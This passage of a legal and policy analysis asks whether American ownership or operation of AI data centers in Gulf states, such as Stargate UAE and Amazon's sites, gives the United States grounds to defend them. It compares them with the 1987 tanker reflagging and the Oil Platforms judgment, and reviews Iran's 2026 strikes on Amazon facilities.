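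Microsoft's stake in G42 is almost the reverse of Chesapeake Shipping, which was an American company even though Kuwait held its stock. Microsoft has a minority stake and a board seat, but G42 is still an Emirati company under Sheikh Tahnoun's control.

The stake probably changed G42's behavior more than reflagging changed the Kuwaiti tanker company's. Reflagging did not require Kuwait to give up its three chartered Soviet tankers, but G42 had to choose between American and Chinese technology. McKinley thinks such arrangements can give Washington "real veto power" over how its partners use AI, though he says they "are not treaties."

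Microsoft's stake in G42 offers weaker protection than either of the other arrangements. A strike on an Amazon region would hit an American company's servers, and a strike on Stargate UAE would at least hit a site where American companies run the machines. A strike on another G42 building would harm Microsoft only as an investor. Under the Barcelona Traction rule, the United States could not bring the usual claim on Microsoft's behalf for damage to G42.

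### American chips and models in a foreign building

An American company can also own the contents of a data center without owning or running the building. Microsoft, for example, had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, according to Middle East Eye. The chips are ordinary movable property, like American cargo in a foreign warehouse. Their owner can sell them or, with the host state's cooperation, ship them home.

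Brookings notes that smugglers can carry standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100, while the huge Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. For Washington, this is mostly a reason to know where the chips are. McKinley wants export approvals to require location tracking, and contracts to require that computing power be cut off automatically if a banned company or person gains access.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires during training, and copying them in effect copies the model. They may be the most valuable American property in a foreign data center, but they are poor grounds for a promise of military protection. A company can keep copies in several countries, so a missile that destroys the servers in Abu Dhabi does not destroy the model. The main danger is theft, which warships and air defenses would not help prevent. McKinley proposes keeping the weights inside secure hardware,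 recording every access and letting American auditors check the records.

Because it controls the weights, the American company can withdraw a model from a site by deleting the local copy and the keys to it, without asking the host state to hand over the building. A tanker owner had no equivalent. But deleting the model leaves the chips, power supply and staff in place, and an Iranian strike would hit those.

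### Government leases and military bases

The American government could itself lease part of a commercial data center, or put a data center on a base where American forces already serve. The equipment could then belong to the United States rather than to a company, and an attacker could not claim to have hit a private business.

These two options offer quite different protection. A lease gives the government a right to use the space on terms negotiated with the landlord, but it brings no troops. A data center inside a base would benefit from the guards and defenses already there, and American forces can normally defend themselves when attacked. Putting a data center on a base is therefore the closest equivalent on land to the Navy's standing mission in 1987.

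An American base abroad usually remains the host state's territory, however. The host lets American forces use it, and agreements between the two governments settle which country's law applies to the troops and their property. The host can refuse to renew those agreements. Putting a civilian data center on a base would also make the base commander responsible for a building whose customers might include banks and hospitals.

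Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times, but it is not part of the base. The data center may benefit from this location if air defenses cover both places, but being nearby creates no legal tie. It may also put the data center at greater risk. Attackers targeted Al Dhafra during the 2026 war, so the American presence there did not keep the area safe.

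### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center that its host state agrees to treat as wholly or partly under another state's law. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the best-known agreement in June 2017. Estonia rents space in a Luxembourg data center for copies of government data and the systems that use them. The agreement's full text is in the bill submitted to Luxembourg's parliament, *Projet de loi portant approbation* (Chambre des Députés, 2017).

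The agreement borrows heavily from diplomatic law:

- Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency.
- Luxembourg may not search or requisition the premises.
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process.
- The data counts as Estonian state archives, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict communications with the site.

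Despite the name, the site is not an embassy. Existing diplomatic law did not cover data centers, so the two countries had to write a separate treaty. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to the site and that the treaty gives no immunity to the people who work there. Luxembourg's law fills gaps in the treaty, and disputes between the two governments can go to three arbitrators.

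The agreement is meant to keep Estonia's records safe if the state itself is in trouble. Either country can end it with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the archives and equipment to Estonia's authorized representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must look after them as carefully as its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. This looks like a provision for a foreign occupation, in which two groups might claim to be Estonia's government.

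In 1987 the United States defended the tankers that its law governed. The 2017 agreement, by contrast, gives Estonia strong control over the site but requires Luxembourg to protect it against intrusion and damage, to the same standard as it protects itself. The government's commentary refers to NATO standards for physical security. Estonia does not have to send anyone to defend the building, and would be less likely than Luxembourg to be able to.

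Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Monaco was worried about cyberattacks and natural disasters, and its territory of two square kilometers is too small for a distant backup. Both agreements cover government data, whereas Stargate UAE is a commercial site, many times larger, meant to run models for customers.

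Saudi Arabia proposed something more ambitious in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. Artificial intelligence appears only in the title, as O'Connell, in *KSA*, points out, and the draft is really about foreign law in Saudi data centers. It would create three kinds of hub, which Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes:

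| Hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government only | Immunities set by a treaty with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | A foreign operator, under a treaty between the two states | The foreign state's law, to the extent agreed |
| Virtual | A service provider's customers | The law of a country where the customer lives or is incorporated, for the customer's content |

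The extended hub is the most relevant to an American AI company, because a private hub is only for governments and a virtual hub changes the law only for customers' content. It also gives the foreign government, which the draft calls the guest country, the role closest to a flag state's. That government would have to ensure that its operators followed the relevant laws and security standards, much as the law of the sea requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships.

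Saudi Arabia would still be responsible for defense. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the guest country would manage a private hub while Saudi Arabia provided protection and resources, and the same terms would apply to an extended hub unless the governments agreed otherwise. Saudi authorities could enter in an emergency. A treaty could in principle add an American security guarantee, but the draft does not call for one.

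Saudi Arabia would also keep the right to end any arrangement to protect its security or sovereignty, or if it broke off relations with the guest country. According to Al Tamimi & Company, the transition period would be 120 days for virtual hubs and set by treaty for the others. An operator could move a large AI data center's data in 120 days, but could hardly move its buildings and power supply.

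CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the draft as neither enacted nor in force. For now, American companies in Saudi Arabia have to rely on ordinary contracts and export approvals.

### Comparison with the 1987 flag

A data center would need several separate arrangements to match what the flag gave Kuwait's tankers. Washington would also have to make a new decision to defend it. In the table, requisition refers to a power of the United States, except for data embassies, where the relevant rule limits the host state.

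| Tie | Public nationality | Jurisdiction | Requisition | Who can end it | Standing US protection mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American flag, 1987 | Yes, for the ship | American, over the ship | Yes, of use or title | The owner, with US consent | Yes, the Navy's |
| American ownership of the site | Only for the company | American over the company, host's over the site | Not without the host's cooperation | The owner, by selling, or the host, by seizing the site | No |
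| American operation | Only for the operator | American over the operator, host's over the site | No | Either party, under the contract | No |
| American-owned chips or weights | Only for the owner | American over the owner, host's over the site | Not without the host's cooperation | The owner, by removing chips or deleting weights | No |
| Export license | No | American, over transfer and use of the chips | No | Washington | No |
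| US government lease | Only for the tenant | Host's, subject to any immunity | Unnecessary for US-owned equipment | Either party, under the lease | No |
| Place inside a US base | Only for the forces and their property | Divided by agreement | Unnecessary for US-owned equipment | Either government, under the base agreement | Partly, through the base's own defenses |
| Data embassy | No, but a treaty names the guest state | Guest state's over data, host's over the rest | Host gives up its right | Either state in Luxembourg; Saudi Arabia under its draft law | No, the host protects it |

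## Whether an attack on American-owned compute abroad is an attack on the United States

American ties to a foreign data center do not create a standing mission to defend it, but the United States could still retaliate after an attack. The UN Charter bars states from using force against each other except in self-defense or with Security Council authorization. Article 51 recognizes a right of individual or collective self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," meaning a grave use of force against a state. An Iranian missile that destroyed an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi would be an armed attack on the United Arab Emirates. Would it also be one on the United States?

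No court has ruled on such a case. The best guide is the International Court of Justice's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)*, which concerned the tanker escorts. To decide whether the American attacks on Iran's platforms in October 1987 and April 1988 were self-defense, the judges considered, among other things, an attack on a ship that an American company ran under another country's flag.

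### The Oil Platforms case

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in November 1992. The court can hear a case only if both states have consented, and Iran relied on a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1955, when the Shah ruled Iran. The treaty guaranteed freedom of commerce between their territories and gave the court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty. Iran argued that the United States had violated this freedom by destroying its oil platforms. The United States replied that the treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests."

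The judges interpreted this exception in light of the general law on the use of force because they doubted that two governments promising each other "firm and enduring peace" had meant to permit unlawful attacks. They therefore ruled on self-defense, even though the dispute arose under a commercial treaty.

The United States had to show four things:

1. Someone had attacked the United States itself.
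2. Iran was responsible.
3. The attack was serious enough to count as an armed attack. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the court had distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force" from lesser ones.
4. The American response was necessary and proportionate, and its targets were military.

The first condition mattered because the United States did not claim to be defending other countries' ships. Defending them would have been collective self-defense, which requires a request from the state that considers itself the victim.

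William Taft represented the United States as the State Department's legal adviser. As deputy secretary of defense in 1987, he had requested the safety waivers for the tankers.

### Proof, intent and gravity

The American case began with the missile that hit the reflagged tanker Sea Isle City. Taft's team had satellite pictures of missile sites at Faw, expert reports, and a statement from a Kuwaiti officer who had watched a missile pass overhead. The judges found the pictures unclear. The officer had made his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact, and the Arabic version of his statement left out the missile's direction. The Americans had no fragments of the missile. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired it to draw other countries into the war.

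The court applied a demanding standard of proof. It held only that the United States had failed to prove that Iran fired the missile, and it took a similar view of the mine that damaged the frigate Samuel B. Roberts. The serial numbers on nearby mines matched those on mines found aboard the Iran Ajr, but the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive," because Iraq was laying mines too.

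The judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for every incident up to October 1987, and still found that the incidents, even taken together, were not grave enough to be an armed attack. They reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at Sea Isle City in particular, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. The United States also had not shown that Iran Ajr's mines were meant specifically for American ships, or that Iran had laid the mine that hit Bridgeton to harm that ship or another American one.

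The reasoning on intent is the least convincing part, because a country that lays mines along a convoy route knows roughly whose ships will hit them, even if it cannot choose which ship.

The American response also failed the test. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested to the judges that attacking them was unnecessary. American forces had also destroyed part of the Rashadat complex as a "target of opportunity." The court thought the Rashadat attack might have been proportionate if the other conditions had been met. It found Operation Praying Mantis disproportionate to the mining of one warship, which had not sunk or lost any crew.

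The court held, by fourteen votes to two, that the treaty's security exception did not justify the American attacks, but that the attacks had not broken the treaty either. Rashadat was under repair when the Navy attacked it, and an American embargo had ended direct trade in Iranian crude before the April 1988 attacks. The attacks had therefore interrupted no commerce between the two countries, and Iran received no compensation.

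A strike on a data center would raise fewer problems of proof and intent. The building has a fixed address, its operator is usually public knowledge, and the attacker may claim responsibility, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards did after the strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026. It is harder to establish whether private property counts as part of the United States.

### The Texaco Caribbean

The court addresses this problem in one sentence of paragraph 64 of the judgment, about the tanker Texaco Caribbean, which hit a mine off Fujairah in August 1987. The United States included the incident in its list of Iranian attacks on American-flagged or American-owned ships. The tanker flew Panama's flag, and its ownership was in dispute. Iran said the owner was Panamanian. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court describes the tanker as under bareboat charter to an American company, which means the company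 hired the ship without a crew and ran it as its own.

The judges reasoned that the ship, "whatever its ownership," did not fly the American flag, and that an attack on it was therefore "not in itself to be equated with an attack on that State."

The judges applied the same distinction to the events before Operation Praying Mantis. Apart from the Roberts, they wrote, they knew of no further attacks on American-flagged ships, "as distinct from United States-owned vessels." In a separate part of the judgment, on an American counterclaim, the court lists three attacks on American-owned ships between the two American operations: those on the Lucy and the Diana, registered in Liberia, and the Esso Freeport, registered in the Bahamas. None of these attacks counted toward the American claim of self-defense.

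The court considered a merchant ship's flag rather than its ownership, and a data center has no flag. On this reasoning, an attack on Amazon's building in the UAE is no more an attack on the United States than the mining of the Texaco Caribbean was. Having an American operator does not help either, because a company that charters a ship bareboat operates it without changing its flag. OpenAI's and Oracle's role at Stargate UAE would therefore not make the site American in this sense.

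A building in Abu Dhabi is already under the protection of the UAE, so it does not need ownership as a substitute for a flag. This weakens the objection that the court was choosing between a flag and an owner, and that ownership should count where no flag is possible. The words "in itself" leave some room for a case with additional facts, but the court did not say which facts would be enough.

Later legal work supports the narrow reading. Graham (2024), in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, sets out rules drafted with a group of specialists that included Wolfrum, whose study of the reflagging is among the sources above. The manual has no binding force. It lists the interests outside a state's territory that the ban on force protects:

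- ships and aircraft registered in the state
- its embassies, consulates and military bases
- its other official installations abroad

Private property is not on the list. For ships, Graham cites Oil Platforms for the rule that the flag counts regardless of ownership.

The list suggests that the United States could make a data center American in this sense by putting it on a military base or running it as an official installation. Buying cloud services from the data center's owner would probably not be enough.

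### Open questions and objections

The International Court of Justice left open how small an armed attack can be. It did not "exclude the possibility" that mining a single warship could justify self-defense. The claim about Sea Isle City failed on other grounds, so the court never held that an attack on one American-flagged merchant ship would be too minor. The judges also treated that tanker as American without asking whether it had a genuine link to the United States. The court therefore did not reject the legal premise of the reflagging, although it did not expressly endorse it either.

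The US government rejects the gravity requirement. The Pentagon's law of war manual, which Graham quotes, states that self-defense "potentially applies against any illegal use of force." Taft argued in the *Yale Journal of International Law* in 2004 that the court's threshold would encourage countries to make a series of small attacks in the hope of avoiding a response. This objection is serious because it describes Iran's use of mines in 1987 quite well. But Germany, France and Finland have sided with the court on this point.

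Several judges had objections, though most of them voted with the majority. Thomas Buergenthal thought the treaty gave the court no authority to rule on self-defense in general. Rosalyn Higgins complained that her colleagues had not explained how much proof they required. Bruno Simma argued that a victim could use limited, proportionate force against an attack too small to count as an armed attack. The two judges who voted against the main ruling, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Nabil Elaraby, thought the American attacks had broken the treaty.

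Scholars disagreed too. Von Carlowitz, who had been one of Iran's lawyers in the case, praises the judgment in *Interpreting Self-Defense Restrictively* for emphasizing the limits on force at a time when governments and writers were challenging them. *The Oil Platforms Case* concludes that the court mishandled the dispute and treated self-defense inadequately.

Most of these objections concern jurisdiction, proof and gravity. Even if the court had accepted all of them, it would not follow that American ownership makes a building part of the United States.

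### Three grounds for American force

After a strike in the UAE, the simplest legal basis for an American response would be the UAE's own right of self-defense. On March 11, 2026, the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan in *Resolution 2817 (2026)*. It called them "armed attacks" and affirmed the right of individual or collective self-defense, without needing to consider who owned the buildings Iran had hit.

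Under the rule the court stated in Oil Platforms, however, the victim has to ask for help. The UAE told the United Nations that it had the right to defend itself "individually or collectively," according to Khaleej Times' *'Our people have defied attacks'*, but that general statement is not a request to Washington. An Emirati government under attack might well make one, or it might prefer to negotiate with Iran or keep American bombers out of a dispute it hoped to contain. Without a request, the United States would have no right to act on the UAE's behalf, however large the American company's losses were. The United States needed no such request from Kuwait in 1987 because the tankers were legally American.

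Iran also disputes that the UAE is simply a victim. Reuters (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador, in a letter to the UN secretary-general, demanded compensation from the UAE for letting the United States use Emirati territory to attack Iran. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition, a state that lets another use its territory for aggression can itself be guilty of aggression. Iran's argument therefore depends on whether the American attack was aggression, which the United States denies. The argument resembles Iran's complaint in the 1980s that Kuwait was practically fighting on Iraq's side.

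A second possible ground is the protection of American citizens, since the United States has sometimes treated attacks on them abroad as attacks on itself. In 1998 it told the Security Council that it was responding to armed attacks on its embassies "and United States nationals." It later cited the attack in Benghazi, Libya, that killed its ambassador and three other Americans. Both cases involved official posts.

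Governments and lawyers who accept a separate right to protect citizens abroad usually limit it to rescuing people in immediate danger when the local government cannot or will not do so. The standard example is Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda. This rescue justification fits an attack on a data center badly. Few people work there, the UAE would presumably try to protect them, and evacuating them would not require bombing Iran. The United States would have a better case if a strike killed many Americans, but that case would depend on the deaths rather than on American ownership of the data center.

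The remaining option is to read Article 51 more broadly. Under the American view that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense, the attack would not have to meet a threshold of gravity. But to show that Iran had attacked the United States, Washington would have to argue that Iran chose the site because it was American and hit it to coerce the US government. The court's interest in intent gives this argument some support, since one weakness of the American case in 2003 was that the mines and missiles might have hit anyone. But the judges treated intent and the flag as separate problems, and nothing in the judgment suggests that one can replace the other.

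The broader reading would also have consequences that the United States might not like. If an attack on a company's property counted as an attack on the company's home country, China could claim self-defense whenever someone bombed a Chinese-owned port or power station abroad. Large companies own property in dozens of countries, so many local wars would give outside powers a legal reason to join.

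The American government did not argue in March 2026 that an attack on American-owned compute abroad was an attack on the United States. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz justified the war against Iran as necessary to protect American forces, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and regional allies and partners, and as collective self-defense of Israel. He did not mention American companies or data centers, although Iran had struck Amazon's sites more than a week earlier. The omission is fairly weak evidence of the American legal view, because Waltz was mainly justifying a war that had begun before those strikes. Washington was already fighting Iran, so it did not need a separate legal basis for responding to the strikes, as it would if Iran struck a single American-owned site in peacetime.

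Shipping still gets special treatment in these documents. In the resolution that condemned attacks on the Gulf states, the UN Security Council also took note of countries' right "to defend their vessels from attacks and provocations," but it recognized no similar right to defend their companies' buildings.

### What the owner can claim

The legal effects of American ownership concern compensation. Under the Barcelona Traction rule, the UAE would normally be the country to claim against Iran for damage to a data center owned by an American company's Emirati subsidiary. The International Court of Justice worried that letting shareholders' governments claim as well would lead to competing claims over the same loss, though it recognized narrow exceptions, such as when the company has ceased to exist. Even if the United States could claim for all the damage, it would not gain a right to use force.

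Investment treaties can give the parent company more direct rights. Many protect foreign investors who own local companies and let those investors take the host state to arbitration. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises technology companies to check which treaties cover their sites. The usual promise of "full protection and security" requires the host to take reasonable care to protect an investment, though exceptions for national security may weaken this duty during a war. Leeds Beckett University (2026) points to Article 4 of the US–Bahrain investment treaty as a basis for compensation over Amazon's site in Bahrain.

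Such a claim would be against Bahrain, not Iran. American ownership may therefore give a company a stronger legal case against the ally that failed to protect its data center than against the country that attacked it.

### When a data center becomes a lawful target

A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, determines whether a particular object is a lawful target once a war has begun, regardless of who started the war. Iran could violate the UN Charter by attacking the UAE and still choose a lawful target there. It could also attack a civilian building illegally during a war it was legally entitled to fight.

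An object is civilian unless it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it would offer a "definite military advantage" at the time. Ownership is not part of this test, so a private data center can be a lawful target and a government one can be civilian.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the fullest analysis of the 2026 strikes, applies this test to cloud computing. A data center that stores military intelligence or runs AI for military operations would qualify, but one that holds personnel records for park rangers would not. The particular building has to be in military use, or its owner or a military has to plan such use. It is not enough that the company has a military contract somewhere or that a military once trained a model at the site. An attacker in doubt must generally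 treat the building as civilian.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military. Attacking a site to find out its role would be illegal, because an attacker has to identify a military target before it fires. There is no public evidence that any military was using these sites. The Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, so the sites were unlikely to be handling sensitive American military work, though an official could have authorized an exception.

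Lawyers disagree about how strongly to condemn the attacks. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) call them likely war crimes. They think striking a shared data center might be indiscriminate even if a military were using it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. Just Security agrees that the attacks were illegal if the sites had no military use, but considers the public information too thin for a final judgment. Its caution seems right, since neither Amazon's customer list nor Iran's intelligence is public, but on the evidence available Iran has not justified the strikes.

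Iran's defense of the strikes resembles the American defense in Oil Platforms. The United States argued that commercial oil platforms had become military targets because Iranian forces used them to watch ships, relay messages and launch attacks. The evidence about Rashadat did not convince the court, and the United States offered none about the other two platforms. If judges held Iran to the same standard, it would need evidence of what Amazon's servers were doing.

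Military work would make that much easier. The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, an "entire physical object" can become a target once it contributes effectively to military action. Cloud companies often keep different customers' data on the same machines and separate it with software. Hickey and colleagues warn that an attacker could treat the shared hardware as military, and that many companies cannot yet physically separate military data from civilian data.

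The remaining protection is the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as wholly military once part of it qualifies as a military target, so an attacker does not have to weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh it. The American view would therefore make it easier for Iran to justify destroying an American data center shared by military and civilian users.

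Both views require the attacker to consider people nearby and foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, such as deaths after a hospital loses its systems. Losing access to bank accounts for a few days does not count unless it leads to something worse. If a military has copied its data to several sites, destroying one gives the attacker less advantage, which makes it harder to justify much harm to civilians.

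Foreign ownership has not protected communications equipment in the past. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables at Manila to isolate the Spanish forces there. Britain was neutral, but an arbitration tribunal rejected its claim for compensation in 1923 (Abuwasel 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*).

Countries at war must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control. For data centers, this could mean housing military work in separate buildings, or at least keeping it away from hospital and banking systems. Separation would also help the owner argue that a commercial site is civilian.

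It would not make the site American. Putting the data center on an American base might, but a data center there is more likely to be doing military work. Moffet and Travers also note that its location alone could make it a lawful target. Steps that strengthen Washington's legal right to respond can therefore also strengthen Iran's legal case for attacking the site during a war.

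## Iran's strikes on American-operated data centers in 2026

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers are the first direct evidence of how an enemy treats American-run compute in an allied country, although Iran was already at war with the United States when it launched them.

### The strikes of March 1

Amazon first reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centers in the UAE at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in the UAE), "creating sparks and fire." About 60 services failed, and Amazon did not confirm that Iran was responsible, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, says the drones arrived before sunrise, perhaps because someone mistook the Pacific time for local time.

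On March 2 Amazon gave a fuller account, preserved in the outage tracker Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and another had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places water used to fight the fires did further damage.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones," each with one or more data centers and its own power supply. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should survive the loss of either. The UAE region had three zones, and the strikes crippled two of them. The third kept running, but some of its services failed because they depended on the other two. Separate zones protect well against an ordinary fire or power cut, which rarely affects two at once, but an attacker can hit two on the same day.

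The outages disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The services Amazon listed as failed were mainly storage, databases and general computing. The strikes hit ordinary cloud regions, whereas a campus built for AI, such as Stargate UAE, would be a larger and more conspicuous target.

RUSI thinks Iran very probably aimed at the two Emirati sites, since its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones can easily hit a building that size. An accident is also unlikely because two separate Amazon zones were hit. Iran's target in Bahrain is less clear. Amazon reported a drone strike nearby, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a drone, so Iran may have been aiming at something else.

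### Iran's lists of targets

On March 11 Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, all belonging to American companies. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts six IBM sites, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and the defense software company Palantir.

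Many of the sites that Tasnim listed as "enemy technology infrastructure" were not data centers. Euronews (2026) reported that the list included Palantir's main offices in Tel Aviv and Nvidia's engineering center there.

The same day, a strike in Tehran disrupted pay for the Guards and the Iranian army by hitting a data center linked to Bank Sepah that held their salary records. Iran may have been threatening to retaliate in kind, much as it had for Iraqi attacks on ships in the 1980s, but the order of the two events is uncertain.

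The second list, on March 31, named companies instead of sites. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* gives all 18 names:

- **Technology:** Apple, Cisco, Dell, G42, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and Spire Solution
- **Other industries:** Boeing, GE, JP Morgan and Tesla

Iran's Revolutionary Guards listed sixteen American companies and two Emirati ones as potential targets, according to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies* (2026). The Guards accused American technology and AI companies of helping to find and track Iranians for assassination. They warned that from 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, they would hit one of the listed companies' facilities "for every assassination in Iran." They told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate.

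In April Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, along with every firm in the region that had "American shareholders."

Amazon is not among the 18 names, although some news reports listed it as under threat. It was still the next company Iran hit. An April 1 strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times source cited by Pattanaik (2026) in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

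The building was reportedly the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's leading telecommunications company, which manages Amazon's systems there (Business Today, *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, 2026). If so, Iran hit a Bahraini company's headquarters and described it as an American target.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on April 2 that they had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain and hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government media office called the Oracle claim false (Xinhua, *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny*, 2026).

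### Damage and repairs

Amazon first expected repairs to take at least a day. On March 24 it told the news agency AFP that drone attacks in the area had disrupted its Bahrain service again but did not specify any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

The best running record comes from MongoDB, an American database company that rents servers from Amazon. In *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), MongoDB warned on March 26 that its systems in Bahrain might not work normally. On April 1, about half an hour before the Guards' deadline, it reported that they were not working at all and that customers could no longer move them elsewhere or restore backups. Amazon's Bahrain region may therefore have failed before that day's strike.

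By April 30 Amazon expected repairs to take several months, and its status page listed 31 services as disrupted, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*.

The Guards claimed a third attack in Bahrain on July 21, after the ceasefire had collapsed. They said several cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin (Kamiar, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Neither Amazon nor either government had responded when Kamiar's report appeared. Amazon's status page did not confirm the strike either (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026).

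Outsiders could hardly have checked the claim by seeing whether the service went down, because the region had already been down for months. The Guards had claimed in April to have destroyed what sounds like the same facility, so at least one of the claims was probably exaggerated.

On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in one of the three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A copy of the notice in StatusGator's *Amazon Web Services Region Availability* lists all three Emirati zones as affected, including the one that was still running in March. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months."

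The direct loss to Amazon was small for a company its size. It waived customers' charges for March, worth an estimated $150 million, and then suspended billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The waived charges equal about 1 percent of its cloud business's average monthly revenue worldwide, based on second-quarter revenue of $42.2 billion. The estimate excludes damage to buildings and equipment. Most customers rebuilt their systems in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach, but customers whose only copy was in the lost zone could not.

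### Did the American link attract the strikes?

Iran did single out American technology companies. Every site on the first list belonged to an American firm, and all but two of the companies on the second list were American. RUSI points out that Iran could have frightened investors by hitting any foreign company's data center in the Gulf, and that Alibaba and other Chinese firms have a small but growing presence there. Yet neither list included a Chinese company. RUSI thinks American firms were more attractive targets because they drive the US stock market, so hurting them would also hurt President Trump's economic agenda.

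The American military's use of cloud computing gave Iran a second reason for the strikes. The Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and RUSI notes that Maven, the military's AI targeting system, runs on Amazon's cloud. Analysts interviewed in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) also connected the strikes to AI's growing strategic role.

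But RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit were doing any military work. If so, Iran was reacting to Amazon's work for the Pentagon in general.

In 1987 Washington could promise that the reflagged tankers carried nothing for Iraq's war effort. The large American cloud companies cannot promise that they do no military work, because the US military is one of their customers. At best they could promise that a particular data center does none, and Iran would have little reason to believe them.

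Iran's test of nationality was also much looser than the International Court of Justice's, which depended on a ship's flag rather than its owner. Iran's threat in April covered any company with American shareholders, which nearly every large listed company has. A small American stake is therefore enough to make a company a target, but it gives the United States no legal ground to defend the company.

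Iran may have put G42 on the second list because it regarded the company as an American partner, given Microsoft's stake. It may also have wanted to threaten the Emirati government, since Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42.

Most of Iran's targets had little to do with American companies. ACLED, a nonprofit that tracks political violence, counted 172 attacks by Iran and its Iraqi allies on non-military sites in the six Gulf monarchies between February 28 and July 30. Of these attacks, 48 percent targeted energy facilities and 27 percent targeted airports and ports (*The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit*, 2026). ACLED groups data centers with factories, financial centers and tall buildings, a category that accounts for 32 attacks. The confirmed strikes on data centers all involved Amazon, although Microsoft, Google and Oracle also have facilities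 in the region.

The changes over time are more informative. ACLED divides the war into the first round of fighting, the ceasefire and negotiations, and the period after the two sides signed a memorandum on June 17:

| Attacks on non-military sites | UAE | Kuwait | Bahrain | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Oman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28–April 8 | 47 | 32 | 27 | 26 | 11 | 7 |
| April 9–June 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
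| June 18–July 30 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

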